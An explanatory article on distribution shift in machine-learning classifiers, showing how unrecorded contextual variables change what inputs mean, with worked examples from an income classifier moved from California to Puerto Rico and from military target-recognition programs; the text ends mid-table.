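# Distribution shift and missing contextual variables: why learned classifiers fail in new settings

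## What distribution shift is and how a missing variable causes errors

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning program learned from and the data it is used on. The term comes up mostly with learned classifiers, which are programs that assign inputs to categories by rules fitted to labelled examples. A classifier might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Hospitals, banks and armies often use such a program in a setting (a place, time, population and set of equipment) other than the one that supplied its examples, and its accuracy tends to fall there. Sometimes the new inputs look different from the old ones, and sometimes they look the same but belong in a different category because a fact that nobody recorded has changed.

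### What a test score measures

Developers fit a classifier to examples that each pair an input x, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a form, with its correct label y. The fitting procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels. The input features that end up driving the output are the classifier's cues. Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and with plenty of data a well-fitted score comes close to P(y | x), the share of training examples with input x that had the label y. Because the procedure uses only these frequencies, it treats a cue that goes with the label for a lasting reason the same as one that goes with it through an accident of data collection.

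To check the result, developers hold back some of the examples and count the classifier's mistakes on them. For a classifier f in a setting e, the error rate is

errorₑ(f) = Σₓ Pₑ(x) · Pₑ(y ≠ f(x) | x)

A classifier's error rate in a setting is how often each input occurs times how often the classifier is wrong about that input, added up over all inputs. The held-back examples come from the training setting, so they estimate the error rate there. Both factors can differ in the deployment setting, where people use the classifier, and the estimate is then no longer valid, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Engineers call the belief that future inputs will follow the training distribution the "closed-world assumption" (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance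 of AI and Autonomous Systems*). External validation, a test on data from a place that supplied none of the training data, gives a sound estimate for that place but doesn't establish the error rate elsewhere.

### Input shift, relation shift and label shift

Distribution shift in the strict sense is any difference between settings in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The error formula has two factors, and each can move. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give short medical examples for the standard types:

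- Input shift: the mix of inputs Pₑ(x) changes while each input keeps its relation to the label. A model trained on younger patients meets an older population. The literature says covariate shift or X-shift.
- Relation shift: the same input goes with the label at a different rate, so Pₑ(y | x) changes. Hospitals revise a treatment protocol, and patients with the same features now have different outcomes. The literature says concept shift or Y|X-shift.
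- Label shift: the base rate Pₑ(y) changes while each label produces its inputs as before. A disease is commoner at one hospital than at another, with identical symptoms.

Label shift overlaps with the other two. In an invented example, 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a symptom. At a hospital where half of all patients are sick, 90% of those with the symptom are sick. At a second hospital, where a tenth are sick, Bayes' theorem gives only 50%, though the disease works the same way. The symptom also becomes rarer, falling from 50% of patients to 18%. This change in the inputs is ambiguous, because it could also mean that the second hospital just admits fewer people with the symptom, and 90% of those who have it are still sick. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which any method that estimates the error rate correctly under input shift gets it wrong under label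 shift, and vice versa.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained models on US census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model whose training sample had too many people aged 25 or under was 69% accurate on the general population. Reweighting the sample to resemble that population raised accuracy to 80%. When the sample had nobody over 25, there were no older people to give more weight, so they had to add data from all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

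Reweighting works when the relation between inputs and outcomes still holds and the training data only has the wrong proportions of cases. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical pair of hospitals where it fails. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, so the same patient yields different readings. Reweighting the first hospital's patients can't correct the sepsis model for this, so the hospital has to calibrate the measurements.

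### How a missing variable changes what an input means

Let z stand for a missing contextual variable: a fact that affects what an input means but is not among the classifier's inputs. The rate at which label y goes with input x in setting e is then an average over the values that z can take:

Pₑ(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · Pₑ(z | x)

This equation follows from the law of total probability and the assumption that, once the input and context are fixed, the label occurs at the same rate in every setting. That is why the first factor has no subscript. The second factor, the mix of contexts behind a given input, differs between settings. A classifier that receives only x can at best learn the average of the label rates across contexts, weighted by the training setting's mix. When the mix changes, the label rate for the same x can change too, even though the label still depends on the input and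 context in the same way.

With only two contexts the size of the effect is easy to read off. Write p₁ and p₂ for the rates of the label in the first and second context, and q for the share of cases that come from the second. The change in meaning between training and deployment is

(p₂ − p₁) × (q in deployment − q in training)

A missing variable therefore does harm only if it makes a difference to the label and its distribution has changed. If either the difference or the change is near zero, leaving the variable out adds little error in the new setting.

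In an example with invented numbers, a classifier scores camera footage for threats to a patrol, and one of its cues is a man with a rifle near a road at night. The missing variable is whether civilians in that district customarily carry rifles. The probability that such a man is a threat is 0.80 in districts without this custom and 0.05 in districts with it. Only 5% of the sightings in training came from districts with the custom, compared with 90% in deployment.

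| | Training setting | Deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings from districts where civilians carry rifles | 5% | 90% |
| True rate of threat, all sightings | 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76 | 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125 |
| Classifier's score | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Harmless people per 1,000 flagged | about 238 | 875 |

The score of 0.76 is correct in training, and it stays the same in deployment because nothing in the footage changes it. An operator who trusts it expects about one in four flagged men to be harmless, but seven in eight are.

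A classifier that also received the custom of the district as an input would score sightings 0.80 in districts without the custom and 0.05 in districts with it. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it would flag 100 of every 1,000 men sighted in deployment, 20 of them harmless. The extra variable would also make it miss 45 real threats among the other 900. The classifier could learn the 0.05 score only because some training sightings came from districts with the custom. If none had, the new input would have had the same value throughout training, and the classifier could have learned nothing from it.

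The quantity that matters is Pₑ(z | x), the mix of contexts among sightings of this cue, which can change even when the overall mix of districts does not. Suppose patrols always spend half their time in each kind of district, but during training the cameras in the rifle-carrying districts mostly pointed away from the roads. Turning those cameras towards the roads increases the share of sightings that come from these districts. The districts, the custom and the danger from any given man are unchanged, but the cue now indicates a different average level of danger. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) shows more generally that, when input and label share a hidden cause, a trained predictor may fail to transfer even if the change of setting does not directly affect the hidden variable or the label.

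The type of shift depends on what the missing variable affects. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases. If the hidden variable affects the label, and the label produces the inputs (as a disease produces symptoms), a change in that variable causes label shift. If it affects only the inputs, and the inputs produce the label, a change causes input shift. If it affects both, which the researchers consider the usual case, the inputs, the base rates and the relations between inputs and label can all change at once. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with the input within every setting, but a regression fitted to the pooled data showed it falling because the hidden variable had a different average in each setting, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Predictions in new settings improved when the researchers added a proxy, a recorded variable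 that carries information about the unrecorded one.

Cai and colleagues deliberately created this kind of error using real records. They trained a model to predict employment among people in West Virginia, left education out of the inputs, and tested the model in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When they added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Because they had removed education themselves, they knew that its absence was one source of the relation shift. The nine-point gain measures the size of that shift only roughly, because education helps predict employment in general, and some of the gain may come from that rather than from correcting the shift.

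### Why watching the inputs cannot reveal a pure relation shift

Organisations that run classifiers often monitor the inputs, because inputs are available immediately and correct labels arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. An input monitor compares recent inputs, or the classifier's scores for them, with a reference sample and raises an alarm when the two differ. No such monitor can detect a pure relation shift, in which Pₑ(y | x) changes but Pₑ(x) does not.

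In two imagined worlds, cameras record identical footage, but about 762 of every 1,000 flagged men are threats in one world and 125 are in the other. A monitor uses only the footage and what can be computed from it, including the classifier's scores and internal activations, so its probability of raising an alarm is the same in both worlds. Its chance of catching the shift therefore equals its chance of a false alarm, and more footage or a better statistic will not change that.

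Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, even someone with complete knowledge of the training distribution and the deployment inputs can identify a classifier's accuracy in deployment only if further assumptions single out one possible Pₑ(y | x). They also offer a practical method for estimating accuracy without deployment labels. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of training-setting examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy in that setting. The share of deployment examples above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy. The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on image and text benchmarks. It would give the same estimate for both rifle worlds.

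Solozobov ran the test on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. Four monitors tracked the distribution of scores, the distribution of input features, the entropy of the predictions and the classifier's confidence. When Solozobov altered only the relation between inputs and repayment, all four showed exactly zero change in every time window. The result follows from the arithmetic, since altering labels cannot change a statistic calculated without them. Tracking how much each input contributes to each prediction does not help either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes this method but acknowledges that a pure relation shift leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so only new labelled data can expose it.

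In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and Yang (2025) report that their algorithm detects concept drift accurately without labels, but such results can hold only for shifts that change the inputs in some way. Many real shifts do, because a new hospital or country usually differs in its mix of people as well as in what a given cue means there. An alarm then shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether their meaning has. The change may also be harmless. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in operation.

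### Hidden contexts and the need for labels

The idea that an unseen context can change what visible variables mean is old in machine learning. The standard reference is Widmer and Kubat's *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (*Machine Learning*, 1996). They observe that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. Their practical example is a program that moved work from overloaded computers in a cluster to idle ones. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on how heavily its jobs used the disk, processor and memory, but the program had access only to queue lengths. The same queue length could therefore mean an overloaded computer on one day but not on another.

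Widmer and Kubat's learning algorithms adapt to changes in a hidden context without having to identify it. One keeps a window of recent examples and discards the oldest fifth when its accuracy drops or its number of rules suddenly grows, since either may mean that the context has changed. Another stores old sets of rules and tries them again in case an earlier context has returned. However, both need the correct answer right after every prediction, which a bank waiting two years for a loan to mature can't provide.

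Thirty years later, the dependence on labels remains. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) note that nobody can observe P(y | x) directly in real data streams. Detectors have to infer a change from a classifier's errors, and counting those errors requires true labels. The inference also depends on which classifier is used. On one test stream with gradual drift, a well-known detector's rating fell from 29.6 to 1.1 (higher is better) when the researchers swapped one simple classifier for another.

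### Faults that resemble a missing variable

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training setting only because of how the data arose. Butler and colleagues give the example of skin-cancer images on which doctors had marked suspicious spots in ink. A model can learn to associate the ink with malignancy, and it then fails at a clinic with different marking habits. Removing the marks is a sensible repair because the problem is something the input contains. Removing the rifle from the footage would not help, because the rifle does carry information about danger once the context is known. A shortcut and a missing variable can occur together, since a clinic's marking habits are themselves unrecorded.

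An unfamiliar input is one unlike anything in the training data, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe, an example from Hodge and colleagues. Out-of-distribution detection methods are meant to flag such inputs, and many rely on the classifier's own uncertainty or internal features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard detector achieved an AUC of 0.537. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case, here an unfamiliar image, scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A better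 detector might well have caught the dogs, but it would still have no reason to flag the man with the rifle, because the training data contained plenty of similar examples.

In a stale record, the variable is among the inputs but its value is out of date. Suppose the patrol's system did have a column for local custom, but it was filled in ten years ago, before civilians in the district began to carry rifles. Someone would have to update that column, and adding another wouldn't help. A single record can also have a gap. If a nurse forgets to enter one patient's temperature, the analyst can often estimate it from the other patients. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, distinguish this kind of missing data from the case in which a whole setting lacks the variable. They also note that settings can differ in which variables people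 measure, even when the underlying distribution is the same.

Not every relation shift comes from a missing variable. Butler and colleagues list three sources that produce the same statistical pattern: the causal mechanism changed, the distribution of a hidden variable changed, or the process that selects cases into the data distorted the relation. Medical authorities can also redefine the label, as they did when they changed the criteria for sepsis from inflammation to organ dysfunction. The equation above can represent any relation shift if z is the setting itself, but this does not explain why the relation changed. Saying that a variable is missing is therefore informative only if someone can name the variable and show that including it makes the relation agree between settings.

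### Three questions for any failure

1. Did the inputs change? Unlabelled data from both settings can settle this.
2. Did their meaning change? This takes labels from both settings and a comparison at like inputs. Cai and colleagues do it by estimating the model's error in each setting over the inputs that the two have in common. For inputs that occur in only one setting there is nothing to compare.
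3. Would recording one more variable have helped? The variable has to be one that somebody could have recorded before the prediction was due, and the training data must include enough cases from each context. The strongest evidence is a refitted model that includes the variable and does better in the new setting. Without such a test, a missing variable may be a plausible explanation, but it remains a suspicion.

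## An income classifier moved from California to Puerto Rico

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of refitting test on an income classifier in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained the classifier on 20,000 Californian records from the American Community Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau. It predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from nine inputs, including age, sex, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The researchers then added each person's proficiency in English, a survey column that the standard dataset leaves out, and refitted the classifier on Californian records. Accuracy rose to 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico.

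These figures come from the July 2023 version of the team's preprint, now titled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The chart in the conference paper shows slightly different figures, with 81.4% and 71.8% without the English column, and 81.5% and 79.7% with it. Its captions still give the original drops of 10.3 and 2.1 points. The discrepancy doesn't affect anything below.

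Adding the English proficiency column raised accuracy in California by only a tenth of a point, so a developer who chose inputs by how much they helped on held-back Californian records would have had no reason to include it. The small gain also rules out an explanation that was possible in the West Virginia experiment, that the added column simply made the model better everywhere. The eight-point gain in Puerto Rico must therefore come from something that differs between the two places.

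### Splitting the loss into input shift and relation shift

Before looking for a missing variable, Liu and colleagues checked whether the loss in accuracy came from a relation shift. Puerto Ricans differ from Californians in their jobs, hours and schooling, and a classifier can lose accuracy simply because it is applied to more people whose incomes are hard to predict. The researchers separated the two effects with a method from Cai and colleagues, which compares the classifier's mistakes on similar people in both places.

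Write r_CA(x) for the classifier's error rate on Californians with record x, and r_PR(x) for its error rate on Puerto Ricans with the same record. Let S be a shared population, made up mostly of the kinds of people who are common in both places. The rise in the error rate is then the sum of three differences:

- Input shift: average of r_CA over S, minus average of r_CA over California
- Relation shift: average of r_PR over S, minus average of r_CA over S
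- Input shift: average of r_PR over Puerto Rico, minus average of r_PR over S

The three terms add up exactly to the total because the intermediate averages cancel. The relation-shift term changes only the place, and each of the other two changes only the mix of people.

Nobody can draw a sample from S, because it is an artificial population. Cai and colleagues give a kind of person with density p(x) in one place and q(x) in the other a share of S proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is small if either density is small. They approximate S by reweighting real records:

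1. Pool the records from both places, hide the incomes, and train a second classifier to tell from the other columns which place a record came from.
2. Weight each Californian record by the estimated probability that it is Puerto Rican, and each Puerto Rican record by the probability that it is Californian, after correcting for the unequal sample sizes.
3. Compute the income classifier's error rate on each weighted sample. The difference between the two rates is the relation shift.

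Records that the second classifier confidently assigns to one place get almost no weight. Namkoong's lecture slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe the shared inputs as those the classifier cannot confidently assign to one place.

An example with invented numbers has only two kinds of people.

| | Office workers | Shop workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
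| Share of training setting | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of deployment setting | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of shared population | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Error rate in training setting | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| Error rate in deployment setting | 25% | 35% | 33% |

The error rate rises by 16 points, from 17% to 33%. In the shared population, the overall error rate would be 20% with the training setting's error rates and 30% with the deployment setting's, so relation shift accounts for 10 points. Moving from the training mix to the shared mix adds 3 points, and moving from there to the deployment mix adds 3 more, so input shift accounts for the other 6. Reweighting the training data could help with input shift, but not with relation shift.

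In the move from California to Puerto Rico, relation shift accounted for 89% of the loss, or about 9 of the 10.3 points. The exact split depends on the definition of the shared population, but Cai and colleagues reached much the same conclusions with other definitions. They also warn against reading much into how the input shift divides between its two terms.

The nine points attributed to relation shift are a net figure, because a change in the relation between inputs and income can remove some of this classifier's mistakes while adding others. For example, if 30% of people with a given record earn over $50,000 in California but only 10% do in Puerto Rico, a classifier that answers "no" for all of them is wrong 30% of the time in California and 10% of the time in Puerto Rico.

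### Finding the people most affected

To locate the relation shift, Liu and colleagues trained two new income classifiers, one on Californian records and one on Puerto Rican records, both weighted towards the shared population. They calculated the gap between the two predictions for each person, then fitted a shallow decision tree, which sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions, to find the groups with the largest gaps.

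When they did this with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, the tree led to college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked roughly 35 to 50 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. With a neural network, the group was similar, consisting of college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than 35 hours a week. The researchers reasoned that such jobs depend on communication, and that people in Puerto Rico work mainly in Spanish. The statistics identified the group, but the researchers drew on their own knowledge of the two places when they suggested adding English proficiency.

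They also tested a remedy that doesn't require a theory about the cause. They added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico, drawn either at random or only from the affected group, to the 20,000 Californian records. Across five common methods, the records from the affected group raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than the random ones. The advantage held in further runs with 100, 200 and 300 added records.

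The saving in labels is smaller than it looks, however, because the researchers needed labelled Puerto Rican records to find the affected group, and they had a sample of 4,000. With small samples, two of the methods fitted the Puerto Rican records too closely, and the team had to use a different one to search for the group. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

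A few labelled records from the place of deployment also help in choosing between trained models. Choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on Puerto Rican records substantially improved the results of some training methods, including those based on decision trees. Three ways of choosing hyperparameters with Californian records alone made little difference.

### How much English proficiency explains

Liu and colleagues conclude that the missing column "may be one cause" of the relation shift. In his slides, Namkoong goes further and attributes the shift to the missing variable, on the grounds that language affects income. The experiment supports the weaker claim, because English proficiency could affect pay directly or be a proxy for something else that does. Californians who speak little English may earn less for reasons such as recent immigration, and a classifier would learn to lower its predictions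 for them. In Puerto Rico, where Spanish predominates, the same rule would lower predictions for a large part of the population. Because the labour market there is poorer, this would improve accuracy even if language were not the cause of low wages.

In the survey data, 58.9% of Californians earn $50,000 or less, compared with 89.4% of Puerto Ricans. The mix of race and sex is nearly the same in both places. White men, for instance, make up 33% of the Californian records and 35% of the Puerto Rican ones. Monitoring only race and sex would therefore have shown little change, despite the large difference in income.

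The repaired classifier is still far from good. Because so few people in Puerto Rico are high earners, a rule that answers "no" for everyone would be right about 89% of the time there. The original classifier is wrong on 28.6% of people, nearly three times as many as this rule, and the version with English proficiency is wrong on 20.3%, nearly twice as many. Accuracy alone is a crude basis for comparison, since the rule never finds a high earner. But a small drop from California's accuracy doesn't show that a classifier works well in Puerto Rico, where much higher accuracy is easy to achieve.

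### The same column in South Dakota

The researchers repeated the test with South Dakota as the deployment setting. Accuracy fell almost as much as in Puerto Rico, but the English column did not significantly reduce the loss.

| | Puerto Rico | South Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| People earning $50,000 or less (California: 58.9%) | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy lost after the move from California | 10.3 points | 9.9 points |
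| Part of the loss due to relation shift | 89% | 65% |
| Effect of adding English proficiency | loss falls to 2.1 points | no significant improvement |

Input shift plays a larger part in South Dakota, which fits the data, since about 10% of people in the state's records are non-white, compared with 38% in California and 34% in Puerto Rico. Relation shift still accounts for most of the loss, and English proficiency is an unlikely cause of it in a state where most people speak English. The missing variable that matters therefore depends on the move, so no fixed list of extra columns will protect a classifier everywhere.

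Liu and colleagues do not identify what was missing in South Dakota, but they mention differences in the economy, job markets and the cost of living. All of these could change what a given job pays while the threshold stays at $50,000. Such variables would be harder to add than English proficiency. California has residents with good and poor English, so a classifier can learn from Californian records how proficiency relates to income. The state's average wage would be the same in every Californian record, so learning its effect would require training data from several states.

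### Why better training methods did not close the gap

Adding a column is awkward once the data have been collected, and much research instead looks for training methods that make a classifier more robust. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, with 200 configurations of each, including distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a classifier to do well on the worst of a range of imagined distributions. No method was consistently best across seven moves between settings. Adding the English column improved accuracy in Puerto Rico with all 22 methods.

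The August 2025 revision of the preprint by Wang and colleagues extends the comparison to 45 methods and about 90,000 configurations on eight datasets. The robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of the basic model, such as decision trees or a neural network, mattered more than the range of distributions a robust method guarded against. One reason, according to Namkoong's slides, is that the worst-case distributions the methods constructed did not resemble the real differences between states.

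Among the model configurations trained in California, accuracy in California accounted for only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. The researchers also created an artificial input shift within California by training mostly on younger people and testing mostly on older ones. In that experiment, accuracy on the mostly younger population accounted for 84% of the variation in accuracy on the mostly older one. Choosing the model that is most accurate on the original population is therefore reasonable when only the mix of people changes, but much less so when the relation between their characteristics and income changes.

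Cai and colleagues found a related failure in a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images. They examined a method that makes the network's internal features for training images hard to distinguish from those for deployment images. The method reduced the loss from input shift, measured on those features, but the loss from relation shift grew. The classifier was no more accurate on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

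### Which inputs should a classifier use?

If the choice of columns matters more than the training method, a developer needs a rule for choosing them. One rule, from the theory of invariant prediction, is to use only the causes of the outcome. The theory mainly assumes that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every setting. Other inputs may be correlated with the outcome for reasons that don't hold in other settings. In 2016, Peters and colleagues used this idea to discover causes by looking for inputs whose relation to the outcome stays the same across several settings.

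*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out the guarantee behind the rule. It assumes that the inputs include all direct causes of the outcome, and that a new setting can change any of the inputs by any amount, but not the way the outcome arises from its causes. Under these assumptions, the predictor based on the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. The first assumption probably fails in the income example. If English proficiency affects pay, the nine columns left out a cause, and selecting the causal columns among them would not have added it.

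Nastl and Hardt tested the rule on 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a collection of datasets for testing models in new settings. For each task, they sorted the inputs with help from published research and a medical practitioner. They called an input "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider "arguably causal" group also included plausible causes and inputs that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it. They called inputs that the outcome affects "anti-causal".

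In the diabetes task, for example, education, former smoking, sex and marital status were the only 4 of 25 inputs that counted as causal. Obesity and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change a person's weight and habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of both. The study's income task, which had more columns than the one used for Puerto Rico, had 4 causal inputs out of 23.

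In all 16 tasks, models given all the inputs were more accurate than models given only the causal ones, both in the training setting and in the new one. Models given the wider causal group fell between the two. Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in new settings. Training methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than ordinary methods restricted to causal inputs. Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or selected inputs that were no better than the hand-picked ones.

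The model with 23 inputs unsurprisingly beat the one with 4 in the original setting. According to the theory, a causal model might start with lower accuracy but should lose less when it moves to a new setting. Nastl and Hardt found that the causal model's accuracy dropped at least as much as that of the model with all the inputs, which is stronger evidence against the theory. Deciding which inputs are causal is partly a matter of judgement, but the findings held when the researchers moved single inputs from one group to another. They argue that real tables of this kind rarely meet the theory's assumptions, and that its supporters now need to produce real datasets on which causal selection works, but they do not claim to have refuted the theory.

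### Non-causal inputs as proxies for hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that the tables lack important causes, and the non-causal inputs partly stand in for them. One of their examples is a model that predicts which households receive food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with identical records can have different outcomes. If the table has no column for the rules, any column that carries information about them can improve the predictions, whether or not it affects the outcome.

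The simulation with Simpson's paradox shows how this works. In an invented version with two settings, the outcome is y = x − 3u, and u is hidden. In the first setting u is 0, and the points (x, y) are (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the second u is 2, and the points are (4, −2) and (5, −1). Within each setting y rises by one when x does, but the best line through all four points has a slope of about −0.4. A model given only x therefore learns to predict a lower y when x is higher, although x raises y.

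In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a regression on x alone made this mistake. Adding summary statistics of x for each setting, such as its mean, corrected the direction. In the small example, the mean of x is 0.5 in one setting and 4.5 in the other, so it identifies the setting and therefore the value of u. Adding a proxy for u improved predictions further. Using u itself gave the best predictions, but u would be unavailable in practice.

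Three well-known methods for making models robust to new settings failed in much the same way as the regression on x alone. They either look for a single relation that works in every setting or optimize for the worst setting, and neither approach supplies the hidden variable.

In their main theoretical result, Reddy and colleagues prove that when hidden causes shift between settings, a model must learn relations specific to each setting, as well as those that hold everywhere, to maximise the mutual information between its predictions and the true outcomes, a measure of how much the predictions reveal about the outcomes. Inputs that carry information about either the outcome or the hidden cause help the model do this. In experiments on real tabular data, they found signs that hidden causes are common, and that adding informative non-causal inputs improved accuracy in new settings. They set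 aside cases in which the setting carries sensitive information, where the inputs that raise accuracy could also make a classifier unfair. This concern applies to English proficiency if a bank or employer uses the predictions.

The explanation fits Nastl and Hardt's results, but so does a simpler one that needs no hidden cause. An anti-causal input such as high blood pressure may help predict diabetes in a new population merely because diabetes raises blood pressure there too. To tell the two explanations apart in a given task, researchers would have to record the suspected hidden cause and check whether the non-causal input still improves prediction.

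### When causal selection could still win

The guarantee for causal inputs is about the worst case, and a model limited to those inputs is less accurate when the worst does not happen. Suppose a model with only causal inputs is right 75% of the time in every setting, and one with all inputs is right 85% of the time in training. If a non-causal cue weakens in a new setting and the full model's accuracy falls to 80%, the full model is still the better choice. The causal model is better only if the full model loses more than ten points.

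Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations, where causal inputs gave the best accuracy in new settings only after a strong shift. None of their 16 real tasks had such a strong shift. One could occur with the ink marks on skin-cancer images if a clinic stopped marking suspicious spots, which would remove the cue completely. A developer who expects a cue to fail like that has good reason to drop it, even if the classifier becomes somewhat less accurate in its original setting. Dropping every non-causal column as a precaution is riskier when the table lacks some of the causes, because the dropped columns may hold the only information about them.

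## Military target recognition tested from new angles and in bad weather

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from nearly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," Simpson said, and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The news site Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

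The public account has little detail compared with the income study. Neither Simpson nor Defense One disclosed how many images the testers used, described the model, or explained what counted as a right answer. With 20 images, chance could easily move a result of 25% by ten points, but with 2,000 it would rarely move it by more than two. A 25% score is no better than guessing if the program had to pick one of four missile types, but it is well above chance, though still poor, if the program had to find every missile in a wide image. The 90% could be an average of the program's confidence scores or a typical score. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so nobody outside the test can tell which of them lowered the program's accuracy.

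### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier computes its confidence from the same cues as its answer. A classifier with two categories usually adds up the evidence for one category over the other into a single number s, then converts s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The formula does not account for how closely the input resembles the training data. A well-fitted classifier's probabilities match the frequencies in its training setting, but nothing ensures that they will match in other settings.

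In an invented example, a program tells missile launchers from ordinary trucks only by r, the ratio of an object's length to its width in the image. The training images show vehicles from the front at an angle, which makes them look shorter than they are. Launchers appear about five times as long as they are wide, and trucks about three times. The fitted evidence for "launcher" is s = 2.2 × (r − 4). An overhead camera shows the vehicles at their full length, which raises the ratio to seven for launchers and five for trucks.

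| Vehicle and view | Ratio in the image | Score for "launcher" | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, oblique | 3 | 0.10 | Truck, 90% confident |
| Launcher, oblique | 5 | 0.90 | Launcher, 90% confident |
| Truck, overhead | 5 | 0.90 | Launcher, 90% confident (wrong) |
| Launcher, overhead | 7 | 0.999 | Launcher, 99.9% confident |

If a quarter of the vehicles in the overhead images are launchers, the program is right 25% of the time, with an average confidence of about 92%. It assigns its highest confidence to the launcher seen from overhead, even though that ratio never occurred in training, because the ratio is furthest from the dividing line at four. This example shows only how such a result can happen, since nobody has published which cues the Air Force's program used.

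An analyst who double-checked only the answers below 80% confidence would have caught none of the mistaken trucks. Garg and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy without labels would also have missed the problem, because the overhead images score at least as high as the training images. Confidence sometimes drops on unfamiliar images if their cues are weak or conflict. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to measure familiarity separately from confidence.

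### Maven's accuracy from Somalia to Ukraine

More figures are public for Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. It has since grown into a targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Much of what outsiders know about its performance comes from a 2026 book, *Project Maven*, by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

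Accounts of the early versions conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began in late 2017, the software recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections in the Somali deployment were wrong. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that some of the trouble there arose because the software classified each video frame separately, which made its labels flicker on and off, and marked everything it could. The analysts eventually stopped using it. In Afghanistan the next year, the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book.

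The two early figures may both be right, because "accuracy" can mean different things. A program that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 120 rocks has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are wrong.

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the training data was heavily skewed towards deserts. Katie Livingstone wrote in Air Force Times in March 2026 that the rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now dated, and the comparison with humans was rough even then. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The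 team also thought the comparison was unfair because software can search areas far too large for any analyst.

Manson's own figures show what happened when the software moved.

| Place | Success rate |
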